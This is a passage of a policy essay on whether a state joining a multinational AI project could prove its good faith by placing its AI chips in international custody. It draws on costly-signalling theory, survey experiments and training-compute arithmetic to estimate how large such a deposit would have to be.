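# Moving national AI chips into international custody as a signal of good faith

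## What it means to place a country's AI chips in custody

Placing AI chips in international custody is a proposed way for a state to show good faith. The state hands some of the processors it uses to train and run AI to a holder outside its control, which weakens its ability to build advanced AI alone. This might be useful, for example, in a joint project, an AI development programme that several states own and govern together.

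Suppose that such a project exists and that another state, the entrant, asks to join, promising to close its own programme in return for a share in the common one. The founding members have to decide whether to believe it. A sincere entrant would make the same promise and sign the same treaty as one that plans to learn what it can from the project while secretly continuing its own programme. Satellites can detect a construction site or a new power line, but not what a cabinet will want in three years, which the cabinet itself may not know. So the founding members have reason to ask for something that a cheat would be reluctant to give up. Game theorists have models of when such a gesture is believable, but applying them requires knowing what the entrant would give up.

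### The chips and how to count them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors are the best-known kind. Because chips differ widely in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the unit at 989 trillion operations per second on sixteen-bit numbers, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. Memory also matters in training, though Scher and colleagues consider it less important than speed. They acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so their rules apply to total computing capacity instead of a list of products.

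Compute is the capacity that chips supply. The word also stands for the number of operations that a training run uses up.

If the imagined entrant had 100,000 H100-equivalents, its stock would be worth roughly $3 billion, based on Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives estimates that put the power needed to run a cluster of that size at around 100 megawatts. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) used data from the research group Epoch AI to estimate countries' stocks in October 2025 at 1,079,000 H100-equivalents for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the rest of the G7 combined. By those figures, the entrant would have less than half of China's capacity but more than the rest of the G7 combined. However,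 the European Union was already planning five sites of 100,000 or more chips each by 2027, so the same stock would rank lower each year.

The entrant's chips would still be enough for large training runs. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s at half their peak speed would need two years for a run of 10^24 operations, slightly less than went into some near-frontier models in 2025. At the same efficiency, the entrant's chips would finish that run in under three hours. A run of 10^26 operations, which Belfield described in 2024 as the emerging standard for extra government scrutiny, would take them about twelve days. The real times would be longer because large clusters lose some efficiency.

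### Why chips and not something else

An AI programme also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, and in principle an entrant could offer any of these. Data and algorithms make a poor deposit because the giver can keep a copy. Skilled people make a worse one, because engineers sent abroad by their government for a year would return with all their existing knowledge and probably more.

Because a chip can be in only one place at a time, its owner can't use it while it is locked in someone else's facility unless the holder allows it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that states can place verifiable controls on compute more easily than on data or algorithms because compute is a physical asset. Belfield adds that chips are hard to replace, since many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison,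 each of the goods on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that restricts nuclear exports, has between six and fifty-nine manufacturers.

Counting is also easier, up to a point. Scher and colleagues think that data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and power draw, and that intelligence services could probably find sites a tenth as large. Finding smaller sites depends on sales records, interviews and the cooperation of local police. A custodian can check serial numbers to confirm exactly which chips have arrived, but nobody can be as sure about which chips the country kept.

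### Four things that a transfer can change

In an ordinary national data centre, one government has authority over who owns the chips, where they are, who controls physical access to them and which computing jobs, or workloads, they run. A transfer can change any one of these without changing the others. Strictly speaking, custody means only physical control, and the custodian is the state, group of states or international body that has it. If the custodian holds the chips under agreed conditions for returning or forfeiting them, the arrangement is a compute escrow.

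Ownership is the easiest part of custody to transfer and the least reassuring. The entrant could sell all 100,000 chips to the joint project for a token sum and leave them running in its own data centers, under its own guards. If it changed its mind, the sale would not physically prevent it from taking the chips back. The founding members would get more assurance if the entrant kept legal ownership but the chips were somewhere it could not reach.

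Location and physical control are harder to separate. Harack and colleagues compare the problem to that of an embassy, which its own state guards on foreign soil. The entrant might ship its chips to a third country and guard them with its own soldiers, or keep them at home and let foreign inspectors control access. Either arrangement can work for years. In a crisis, though, the host state can always take the building by force, and even in quiet times it can decide which people and equipment get in. A plan that has to work even if a party breaks its promise should therefore give more weight to where the chips are than to who guards them.

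A country can transfer the right to run workloads on its chips without handing over the hardware. Harack and colleagues describe licensing systems in which chips work only with a digital permission. If the founding members issued that permission, an entrant that left would keep its chips but could not use them unless its engineers broke the lock. Belfield discusses a stricter variant in which every party must cryptographically approve a training run before the chips will start, so each party has a veto. Locks that could withstand a capable state do not yet exist, and Scher and colleagues take two to five years as the best available estimate for developing them.

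For the imagined entrant, the main combinations look like this:

| Arrangement for the 100,000 chips | Owner | Location | Physical control | Who decides what runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale on paper | Joint project | Entrant's territory | Entrant | Entrant |
| Licence lock | Entrant | Entrant's territory | Entrant | Entrant, while the licence lasts |
| Escrow with remote use | Entrant | Third country | Custodian | Entrant, until the custodian cuts it off |
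| Sealed storage | Entrant | Third country | Custodian | Nobody |
| Full contribution | Joint project | A founding member | Joint project | Joint project |

How much the entrant gives up varies widely across these rows. Under escrow with remote use, it loses little as long as it complies. Under sealed storage, it loses everything the chips could have produced, while newer chips steadily make them obsolete. Under a full contribution, the chips are used, but for people whose intentions the entrant cannot be sure of, just as they cannot be sure of the entrant's. Harack and colleagues note that any state that hands AI resources to another must first judge the risk of misuse tolerable, and an entrant would have to make that judgement about the founding members.

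### Proposals that come close

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) comes closest to working out this idea. It examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One of its answers is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the United States forfeits if it breaks its word. If that were money, the government could wait until the repayment date and attack the day after. Compute might avoid this problem. The United States could house a large number of chips in a jurisdiction over which it has little control and keep using them remotely to train or run models, so the chips would not need a return date. If it broke its word, the host could seize or destroy them.

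Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre for inspections, run by a third state or an international institution, which both the inspecting and the inspected side verify and monitor. In normal operation, nothing enters or leaves unless both agree. The centre would mainly run compliance tests on secret material without revealing it. They also see a larger use, in which states place part of their working compute there and would have to leave those chips behind if they left the agreement. States could raise the share gradually and in step with one another. They think building could start soon, though some of the security problems have no publicly known solution.

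The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers want to stop the development of superintelligence until it is safe. The treaty would require each party to gather every cluster larger than sixteen H100-equivalents into declared facilities, open to foreign inspectors, within 120 days. Any later movement of chips would need fourteen days' notice and the approval of an international technical body. Owners would keep title to their chips, and those whose small clusters had to move would use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. The facilities would stay within each party's own jurisdiction, so the entrant's 100,000 chips would not have to move if they were already in one big data centre.

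None of these proposals was written for accession to a joint project. Patell and Guest have in mind a leading power that keeps developing AI and promises not to abuse the result, and remote access suits that promise. An entrant, however, promises to stop developing AI on its own. If it can still train whatever it likes on the deposited chips, it has moved its rival programme abroad without ending it. Accession would therefore require someone to restrict or inspect the workloads as well as hold the hardware. Harack and colleagues imagine mutual deposits, whereas an entrant would move first and receive membership in exchange. Under the MIRI draft, there would be no frontier project to join until the draft's conditions for lifting the halt were met.

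### Whom a joint project should admit

How useful a deposit could be depends on who is allowed to apply, and the existing plans disagree on this. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of membership in international AI bodies. Some bodies are clubs limited to a chosen group. Others are open to all and put development and national sovereignty first, which leaves them with thinner common standards. The organisation that China has proposed, after which the paper is named, is of the second kind.

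Plans for building advanced AI jointly have mostly favoured exclusive membership. An early example, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), proposed a single consortium that would be the only body in the world permitted to develop advanced AI, with its signatories enforcing a moratorium everywhere else. Belfield prefers a partnership of the United States, its allies and leading companies, and calls a joint project with China "neither feasible nor desirable". Belfield contrasts such a project with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Rivals can share a particle accelerator because it has little military value, but frontier AI has a great deal, and a member from a hostile state would be well placed to steal it. Under Belfield's plan, adversaries would get inspections and shared information but not membership.

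Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership that leaves out the United States and China. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries with real AI capabilities that cannot keep up with the frontier alone. For such a group, a shortage of compute is a bigger problem than suspicion. In late 2025, an applicant with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have brought more compute than all the G7 countries except the United States had combined, and the partners would surely rather use those chips than place them in custody.

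A chip deposit would fit most easily into the plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.) The project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany for their place in the chip supply chain. Other states could buy in later. China would be encouraged to do so, and Taiwan is left out of the founding group partly to make that more likely. Every member must ban frontier training outside the project. An entrant with its own chips would be tempted to break that promise, but the terms of entry require it only to buy equity and accept the rules,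 not to deposit chips.

Custody matters only in this middle ground, because a body open to everyone asks for no proof of sincerity and one that bars rivals on principle would not accept any. A deposit also does not fully address Belfield's main worry, theft from inside the project, which an entrant could attempt without any chips. It helps indirectly at best, because stolen models are less useful to a state that has few chips left to run and improve them on.

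### Distance from current policy

No state is known to have handed over AI chips on these terms. Patell and Guest think their escrow idea is far outside what national security officials would now consider, and that the United States would be very unlikely to agree to it today. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their treaty does not exist.

Governments have agreed to much less than custody. In September 2026, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that month, they agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge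 of military AI*. Chips are on the agenda only as goods to be traded. In September, Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that chips already licensed for sale to China were still not being delivered.

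## Why giving up chips might be believed

No state has made such a transfer, so the case for believing one rests on a theory that economists and political scientists developed for other purposes. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, an employer can learn something about a candidate from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful, because weaker candidates find it harder to finish. The degree is a costly signal, an action that is informative because an insincere sender would be less willing to take it. An insincere state would be as willing as a sincere one to merely promise to close its AI programme, but it may be less willing to give up 100,000 chips.

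### Four kinds of cost

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) adapted the idea to relations between states and distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A state sinks costs when it spends money up front that it can't recover, whatever it does next. Mobilising troops is the usual example, though an imperfect one, because it also makes a war easier to win. A state ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it goes back on its word. For example, a president who pledges on television to defend an ally suffers politically only if the ally is attacked and the president backs down in front of the voters.

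Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these definitions depend on two yes-or-no properties: whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. These give four combinations, of which Fearon had named two. Quek called the others installment costs and reducible costs. An installment cost comes later, whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a nuclear base on an ally's territory. The sender bears a reducible cost now but recovers some or all of it by doing what it said it would. For example, a government that builds bomb shelters to show it is ready to fight spends the money now and suffers fewer losses if war comes.

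Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied all four types to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University. They count public pledges to test AI models as tied hands, and investment in testing facilities as a sunk cost. The closest of their examples to chip custody is tools that account for chip use in data centres, which they count as an installment cost because the sender keeps paying for them.

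The arrangements described earlier for the imagined entrant's chips can be sorted in the same way:

| Arrangement | Main type of cost | Lost even if the entrant keeps its promise | Lost in addition if it breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale on paper | Tied hands, weakly | Almost nothing | Some reputation |
| Licence lock | Tied hands | Some freedom of use | Use of the chips, unless its engineers break the lock |
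| Escrow with remote use | Reducible | Convenience and some secrecy | The chips |
| Sealed storage | Reducible, with an installment cost | All computing during storage | The chips, at their aged value |
| Full contribution | Sunk | The chips | Its place in the project |

Most of these arrangements combine more than one type of signal, as Quek says most real signals do. Sealed storage is the clearest case, since the entrant can get back the chips but not the computing it missed while they were stored. Escrow with remote use takes so little from the entrant at the start that it is close to a tied-hands signal, except that a custodian, rather than an electorate, would punish the entrant for breaking its commitment.

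### A price that only the sincere would pay

Suppose, using invented figures, that joining the joint project is worth 10 to a sincere entrant and 16 to an insincere one, which also expects to use the project's methods in its own programme. The founding members ask for chips in batches. With each batch it hands over, the sincere entrant loses 2 and the insincere one loses 5, because the insincere one had plans for those chips.

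The sincere entrant will hand over up to 5 batches, where its loss equals the 10 it gains by joining. The insincere one will hand over only up to 3.2, where its loss equals its gain of 16. If the founding members demand an amount between 3.2 and 5 batches, only the sincere entrant will therefore join. At four batches, for example, the sincere entrant loses 8 to gain 10, while the insincere one would lose 20 to gain 16. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which the two kinds of entrant act differently and so reveal which they are.

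Now suppose each batch given up is a loss of 2 for both entrants. The sincere entrant will still give up at most 5 batches, but the insincere one will give up as many as 8. If the founding members ask for 5 or fewer, both entrants will hand them over and the founding members will learn nothing. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which both kinds of entrant act alike. Asking for 6 or 7 batches is worse, because only the insincere entrant would apply.

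A large loss is therefore not enough by itself to signal good faith. Giving up chips must harm an insincere entrant more than a sincere one, by a wide enough margin to outweigh the insincere entrant's greater gain from entry. Here entry is worth 1.6 times as much to the insincere entrant, so giving up each batch of chips must harm it more than 1.6 times as much as it harms the sincere one.

Giving up chips could be a believable signal because an insincere entrant would lose more than a sincere one. A sincere entrant was going to close its frontier programme anyway, so it loses only what the chips would have earned in ordinary work, say for banks and hospitals. An insincere entrant loses those earnings and its secret programme. The difference shrinks if the insincere entrant has hidden chips to fall back on, or if the sincere entrant's economy depends heavily on the chips it declares.

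The founding members can set terms that affect how much more an insincere entrant loses than a sincere one. If a custodian allowed ordinary workloads to run remotely but blocked frontier training, a sincere entrant would lose little, while an insincere one would lose what it most wanted. This is a good reason to prefer custody to an outright contribution, which would take away both entrants' earnings from ordinary workloads. This argument assumes that the custodian can tell ordinary workloads from frontier training.

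### Building trust in stages

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, and again in a 2005 book, gave a more general reason to expect trustworthy and untrustworthy states to differ in how much risk they will accept. Either kind of state loses the same amount if it cooperates and the other side takes advantage. But an untrustworthy state that cooperates also gives up a chance to take advantage itself, which a trustworthy state never wanted. So there should be some level of risk that only the trustworthy state will accept.

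Kydd's model has two rounds. In each, two states choose simultaneously whether to cooperate, without knowing whether the other is benign or hostile. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) gives the payoffs numerical values. In the second round, a benign state gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if it exploits the other's cooperation, 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if the other exploits it. A hostile state has the same payoffs, except that it gets 2 for exploiting and 1 for mutual cooperation. The first round multiplies these payoffs by a weight for how much is at stake in that round.

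Suppose each side thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is benign, and the first round has a weight of 1, meaning it counts as much as the second. A hostile state that strikes in the first round has a one-in-three chance of winning 2, an expected gain of 0.67. If it instead cooperates first and strikes in the second round, it gains 1 and then 2 against a benign partner but loses 1 against a hostile one, an expected gain of 0.33. It therefore does better by striking at once. With a weight of 0.4, however, the expected gain is 0.53 from pretending to be benign and only 0.27 from striking at once. The two are equal at a weight of two-thirds, and below that a hostile state will pretend at least some of the time.

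With these payoffs, a benign state expects 0.67 from cooperating, whatever the weight, and a third of the weight from holding back, so it is willing to cooperate until the weight reaches 2. Cooperation in the first round is therefore a reliable sign of good intentions when the weight is between two-thirds and 2.

Kydd concludes that such a range exists however little the states trust each other. But by the same arithmetic, if the chance that the other side is benign falls from one in three to one in ten, the range shrinks to weights between 0.2 and 0.25. The founding members would have to set the first exchange almost exactly right, without knowing the payoffs.

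For a joint project, the model suggests admitting an entrant in steps. The entrant would first deposit a limited number of chips in exchange for limited access, then deposit more for greater access later. The first deposit must still be large enough to be a real sacrifice, because an entrant planning to cheat would gladly send a token hundred chips.

### When the cheat stands to gain the most

Patell and Guest, who proposed putting American compute in escrow, reach a much less hopeful result. They imagine a United States on course for a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to win every contest of power indefinitely. A rival must decide whether to attack before that happens. The United States knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but the rival doesn't.

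Each of their four games has the same three steps. First, the United States sends a signal that carries a loss of *m*. The rival then sees the signal and either attacks, in which case each side loses *c*, or waits. If it waits, the United States acquires its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Exploiting it gains an aggressive government V_D and a restrained one nothing, and the rival loses V_B, which is more than *c*. The games differ only in when the United States takes the loss *m*. The examples here again use invented numbers, with *c* at 4, V_D at 10 and V_B at 40.

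Sunk costs fail to signal good faith in this game. A restrained government will accept a sunk cost of up to 4 to avoid losing 4 in an attack. An aggressive government will accept up to 14, because the signal both prevents the attack and secures a gain of 10. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore also deter the restrained one. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since they come later but are just as unavoidable.

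A reducible cost changes the aggressive government's incentive at the last step. It forfeits *m* if it exploits its advantage and recovers *m* if it doesn't, so it holds back only if *m* is at least V_D, here 10. When it is, both kinds of government make the deposit and neither exploits its advantage. The rival learns nothing about American intentions, but it no longer needs to know them. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars usually treat commitment and signalling as alternative ways for an institution to influence states. A deposit of this size works by commitment.

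In theory, a tied-hands signal leads to the same condition. The payoffs of the two games differ only if the rival attacks after the United States has taken on the cost, in which case the United States also loses a reducible cost. An entrant faces a milder form of this risk, since it could ship its chips and then have its application refused. Patell and Guest, however, doubt that damage to a reputation could ever match the value of dominating everyone else. A dominant state would have little reason to fear other countries' disapproval.

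Separation is possible with tied hands or a reducible cost, but only under an extra assumption. Suppose an aggressive government suffers a loss, *r*, from leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that the rival will catch up. If *r* is at least *c*, and the deposit is at least V_D plus *c*, here 14, that government prefers fighting now to holding an unused advantage later. It therefore declines to make the deposit, which reveals that it is aggressive. Sunk and installment costs don't produce separation even under this assumption.

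### When intentions or power change

This argument assumes that a government's intentions are fixed. But they may change, which Patell and Guest call the type-shift problem. A new leader may take office, or the current one may find power more tempting than expected. Let *p* be the probability that a restrained government has turned aggressive by the time it gets its advantage. A rival expects to lose *p* times V_B by waiting and *c* by attacking, so it waits only if *p* ≤ *c*/V_B.

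With a *c* of 4 and a V_B of 40, the rival can tolerate a 10 percent chance of a change for the worse. If its loss from betrayal were 400, it could tolerate only 1 percent. Either limit is hard to meet for long. A 2 percent chance each year adds up to more than 10 percent by the sixth year, even if the original signal was honest.

Patell and Guest apply this condition to the case in which both types hold back. Taken literally, that seems too pessimistic. If the deposit outweighs an aggressive government's gain, it will also hold back a restrained government that turns aggressive. Such a change does harm when the deposit is smaller than the new government's potential gain.

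The deposit may well become too small because of what Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem, which is that a signal sent today has to keep working once the sender is much stronger and richer. If AI makes an economy grow very fast, a sum that looks enormous now may be trivial by the time anyone is tempted to forfeit it.

### From a leading power to an entrant

Patell and Guest consider a United States that is far ahead and wants its rivals to leave it alone. Some of their results apply better than others to an entrant, which is probably behind and wants to be let in.

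The finding on sunk costs assumes that the signal is an equal sacrifice for sincere and insincere entrants, as in the second half of the batch example, where no demand separated them. Money fits this assumption well, but chips fit it only if both types have equally good uses for them. The finding therefore doesn't rule out that a one-off contribution of chips could be convincing.

Chips also differ from money because an entrant that sends them abroad has less to cheat with. The model leaves this out and treats the gain from cheating as the same however large the deposit. Suppose cheating would bring 10 and each batch in custody is worth 1 to the entrant. If the batches were money, it would take ten of them to make cheating unprofitable. If each batch also reduced the gain from cheating by 1, five would be enough. Patell and Guest call measures that remove an option, instead of penalizing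 it, foreclosure guarantees, and they regard complete ones as very hard to achieve. A chip transfer would be a partial one for as long as the entrant couldn't replace the chips.

The deposit must still be at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise, but that gain should be smaller than in Patell and Guest's scenario. A cheating entrant would get a better rival programme, far short of world domination, and would still have to trade and negotiate with the states it had deceived. Its reputation would therefore matter more than that of the United States in their scenario. The size of the gain in chips has to be calculated separately.

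The condition on changing intentions may become stricter. For the founding members, *c* is the loss from turning an applicant down, which is likely to be much smaller than the loss from a war. If they would lose 1 by refusing and 40 by being betrayed, they should refuse whenever the chance of betrayal is above 2.5 percent. If refusal would leave a capable competitor outside with all its chips, *c* is high, and they can accept a higher chance of betrayal.

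The entrant is also likely to be more tempted to leave in the fifth year than on the day of the handover. By then it will be stronger, because its engineers will have learned from the project, and the chips in custody will be old.

### The cost to an honest state

Fearon and Quek wrote mainly about threats, in which a state tries to show that it will fight. An entrant is trying to show that it is harmless, and Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that this is systematically harder, for reasons that apply closely to chips.

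A state that will fight can show it without giving up much. A public threat does it no harm if it means to carry the threat out, and money spent on weapons leaves it better armed. A state that wants to reassure others usually has to weaken itself, by cutting its forces or depending on someone else, and a third country may take advantage. So honest states hesitate and tend to send only small signals, which dishonest states can copy at little risk.

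An entrant's chips may also support its cyber defence and intelligence services, and a hostile neighbour may not have given up any of its own. In the batch example, suppose this insecurity raises the sincere entrant's loss per batch from 2 to 3.2. It would then drop out just after the third batch, slightly before the insincere entrant. The founding members could no longer set a demand that only the sincere entrant would meet, and they would turn away an honest state because it had dangerous neighbours.

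A rising state's intentions are also hard to judge, because while it is weak it has good reason to cooperate whatever it intends to do later. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s, which was cooperating with American-led institutions. Some observers noted that a hostile China would have done the same, to avoid provoking opposition before it was strong. An entrant several years behind the joint project would be in a similar position.

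A government's motives are also hard to judge. It may refuse to part with its chips to protect a secret programme or just its hospitals' computing, and it may part with them gladly to get rid of old stock. Yoder points out that hostile states have every reason to encourage others to believe the harmless explanation.

Reputation adds less credibility to a promise made to a rival than to a threat. Voters who dislike a foreign rival are unlikely to punish their own leader for breaking a promise to it, and Yoder cites experiments in which such punishment was weak or absent. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment from which Takei concluded the opposite, so the question is open.

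Yoder thinks reassurance is possible. One remedy is for the receiving side to keep some precautions against everyone, so that a hostile state gains less by pretending. For instance, the founding members could withhold their most sensitive work from new members for some years. Entry would then be worth less than 16 to the insincere entrant in the example, but also less than 10 to the sincere one.

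### What people do in experiments

The theory assumes that the receiver of a signal works out how much a liar would have lost by sending it. Experiments suggest that people do this imperfectly.

Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, had people play a signalling game for money, one group over the internet and another in a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Senders randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to pay a sunk cost, as the theory predicts. But receivers were no more likely to back down when a sender had paid, even though the game's only equilibrium was a separating one, in which paying reveals high resolve. Of those who received a threat that cost nothing, 51 percent backed down in the internet version and 56 percent at MIT.

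The later experiments in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* tested all four types of cost. In December 2017, Quek recruited 1,707 American adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Every participant read that country X was threatening war unless country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek assigned each of them at random to one type of cost and to one level, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ran up to "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

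| Type of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

At the low cost level of 2, only the reducible cost made the threat more believable. The other types did no better than no cost at all, which fits a conjecture by Fearon that a half-hearted signal can look like weakness. The installment cost had little effect even at 10, where the rise from 4.00 to 4.35 could have been due to chance.

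This is encouraging for escrow, but the ratings in the table range from 3.11 to 4.45 even at a cost of 0, where the four signals are the same. The wording alone changed the ratings by more than a high sunk cost did. At a cost of 10, the reducible cost and tied hands have almost the same rating, so the steep rise for reducible costs is partly due to a low starting point.

Ministers might read signals differently from people doing small tasks online. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, tested this in a survey experiment with decision makers from the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both the leaders and the public saw a state as more resolved when it sank costs or tied its hands. But the leaders' judgments varied considerably, depending on their general outlook on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience. If leaders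 in the founding governments vary in the same way, the same deposit of chips could convince some cabinets but not others.

These experiments all studied resolve. They can show whether people understand that a sender is more likely to keep its word if doing so recovers its costs, and that logic is the same for threats and escrow. But they don't reveal whether people believe a rival that gives something up. Two other experiments bear directly on that question.

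*Quick on the Draw* reports a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public. Respondents took the mobilisation of a small part of an army as good evidence of hostility, but they did not see the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. The public, at least, might also not see a large shipment of chips as conciliatory, while it would immediately take a few chips found in an undeclared building as evidence of hostility.

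Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's two-round game on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, in a laboratory at Purdue University. They varied the stakes of the first round from 0.2 to 2 times those of the second, and told players the chance of a benign partner was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. After the first round, players also guessed their partner's type and earned money if they were right.

The results went in the direction Kydd predicted. When the first round mattered least, benign players sent fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative signals, so cooperation was only weak evidence that a player was benign. When the first round mattered most, they sent nearly 85 percent, but many benign players were no longer willing to risk cooperating. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

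But the players cooperated much less than the model predicts, even though Yoder and Haynes had designed the experiment to favour cooperation. Initial trust also mattered, although Kydd had argued that it need not. When players started with a one-in-three chance of a benign partner, 60 to 80 percent of the benign pairs ended in conflict even at middling stakes. A founding government with so little initial trust might well turn down a sincere entrant whose deposit was the right size.

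## How many chips would have to be handed over

If the entrant deposits 60,000 of its 100,000 AI chips, it makes a serious sacrifice, but the founding members need to know what it could still do with the 40,000 it keeps. The same deposit would leave a state that owned 62,000 chips with almost none, and it would barely affect one that owned a million.

### What the remaining chips can train

If an H100 can perform 10^15 operations per second and a training run achieves 40 percent of this, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, each chip performs about 3.5 × 10^19 useful operations a day. A run of 10^26 operations takes 2.9 million chip-days (the number of chips multiplied by the number of days), so finishing it in 90 days requires about 32,000 chips.

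The entrant would need 29 days for the run with all 100,000 chips and about 72 days with the 40,000 left after the deposit, so the founding members would gain six weeks. To stretch the run to two years, they would have to take 96,000 chips and leave the entrant with about 4,000.

These figures are sensitive to the assumptions. Scher and colleagues assume eight-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast, and 50 percent utilisation. Each chip then does 2.5 times as much, and the entrant could keep only 1,600. The size of the run matters even more:

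| Operations in the run | Chips needed to finish in 90 days | Chips needed to finish in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 40 |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 400 |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 4,000 |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 40,000 |

Which row to use depends on the limit above which training is banned, and proposals for international agreements set limits that differ by a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set such a limit: one at 10^24 operations, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. If the right limit is 10^27, depositing 60,000 chips is enough to hold the entrant back for two years, but if it is 10^24, the entrant has to give up all but 40 of its chips.

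### How large a run is dangerous

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. Some of them had set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic now wants regulation to start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the level it used to support, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). With 40,000 chips, the entrant could have trained a model using 10^26 operations every ten weeks.

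The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more. He used a figure of 3 × 10^26 for one of them, which would take 40,000 chips about seven months. Developers also use many chips on experiments before the final run, but an entrant inside the joint project could learn from the project's experiments instead of running its own.

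The compute needed for a given level of capability is also falling as training methods improve. An older estimate, based on models from 2012 to 2023, was that it falls threefold each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the rate at about sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times, based on the most efficient models from 2023 to 2025. A commenter on the paper objected that this result depends mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Without those models, the commenter expected a figure close to the older estimates.

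The choice between these estimates makes an enormous difference to the deposit. Suppose that a model takes 10^26 operations today. The number of H100s needed to match it in 90 days would fall as follows:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 10,700 | 3,600 |
| 6 times | 5,400 | 900 |
| 16 times | 2,000 | 130 |
| 60 times | 540 | 9 |

The bottom row is probably too extreme to plan around, but large jumps in training efficiency do happen. In September 2026 the AI company Magic matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open Chinese model, with about one-fiftieth of the compute. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) puts the cost at around half a million dollars. About fifty H100s could do that run in three months. The comparison covers only base models, which haven't had the further training that makes them useful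 as assistants or agents.

Falling compute requirements also shorten the two-year delay. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, an entrant with 4,000 chips would finish sooner by waiting eight and a half months before starting its run. By then the job would be less than a third of its original size and would take under seven months. The founding members would have gained about fifteen months instead of twenty-four.

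Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, give a reason to worry less about this. Better methods also help whoever has the most chips, so the joint project would stay ahead of a small rival and could use its lead to build defences. This is less reassuring if the founding members mainly fear a particular capability, such as help with making a biological weapon, rather than being overtaken, because that capability is just as dangerous when someone else has a better model. In that case, they would have to lower the entrant's chip limit every year.

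Official training totals also often leave out the compute used for some ways of improving a model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points to distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another, and to synthetic training data. An entrant with access to the joint project's models would have very good ones to distil from, so it could get further with 4,000 chips than an outsider.

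### Why MIRI chose sixteen

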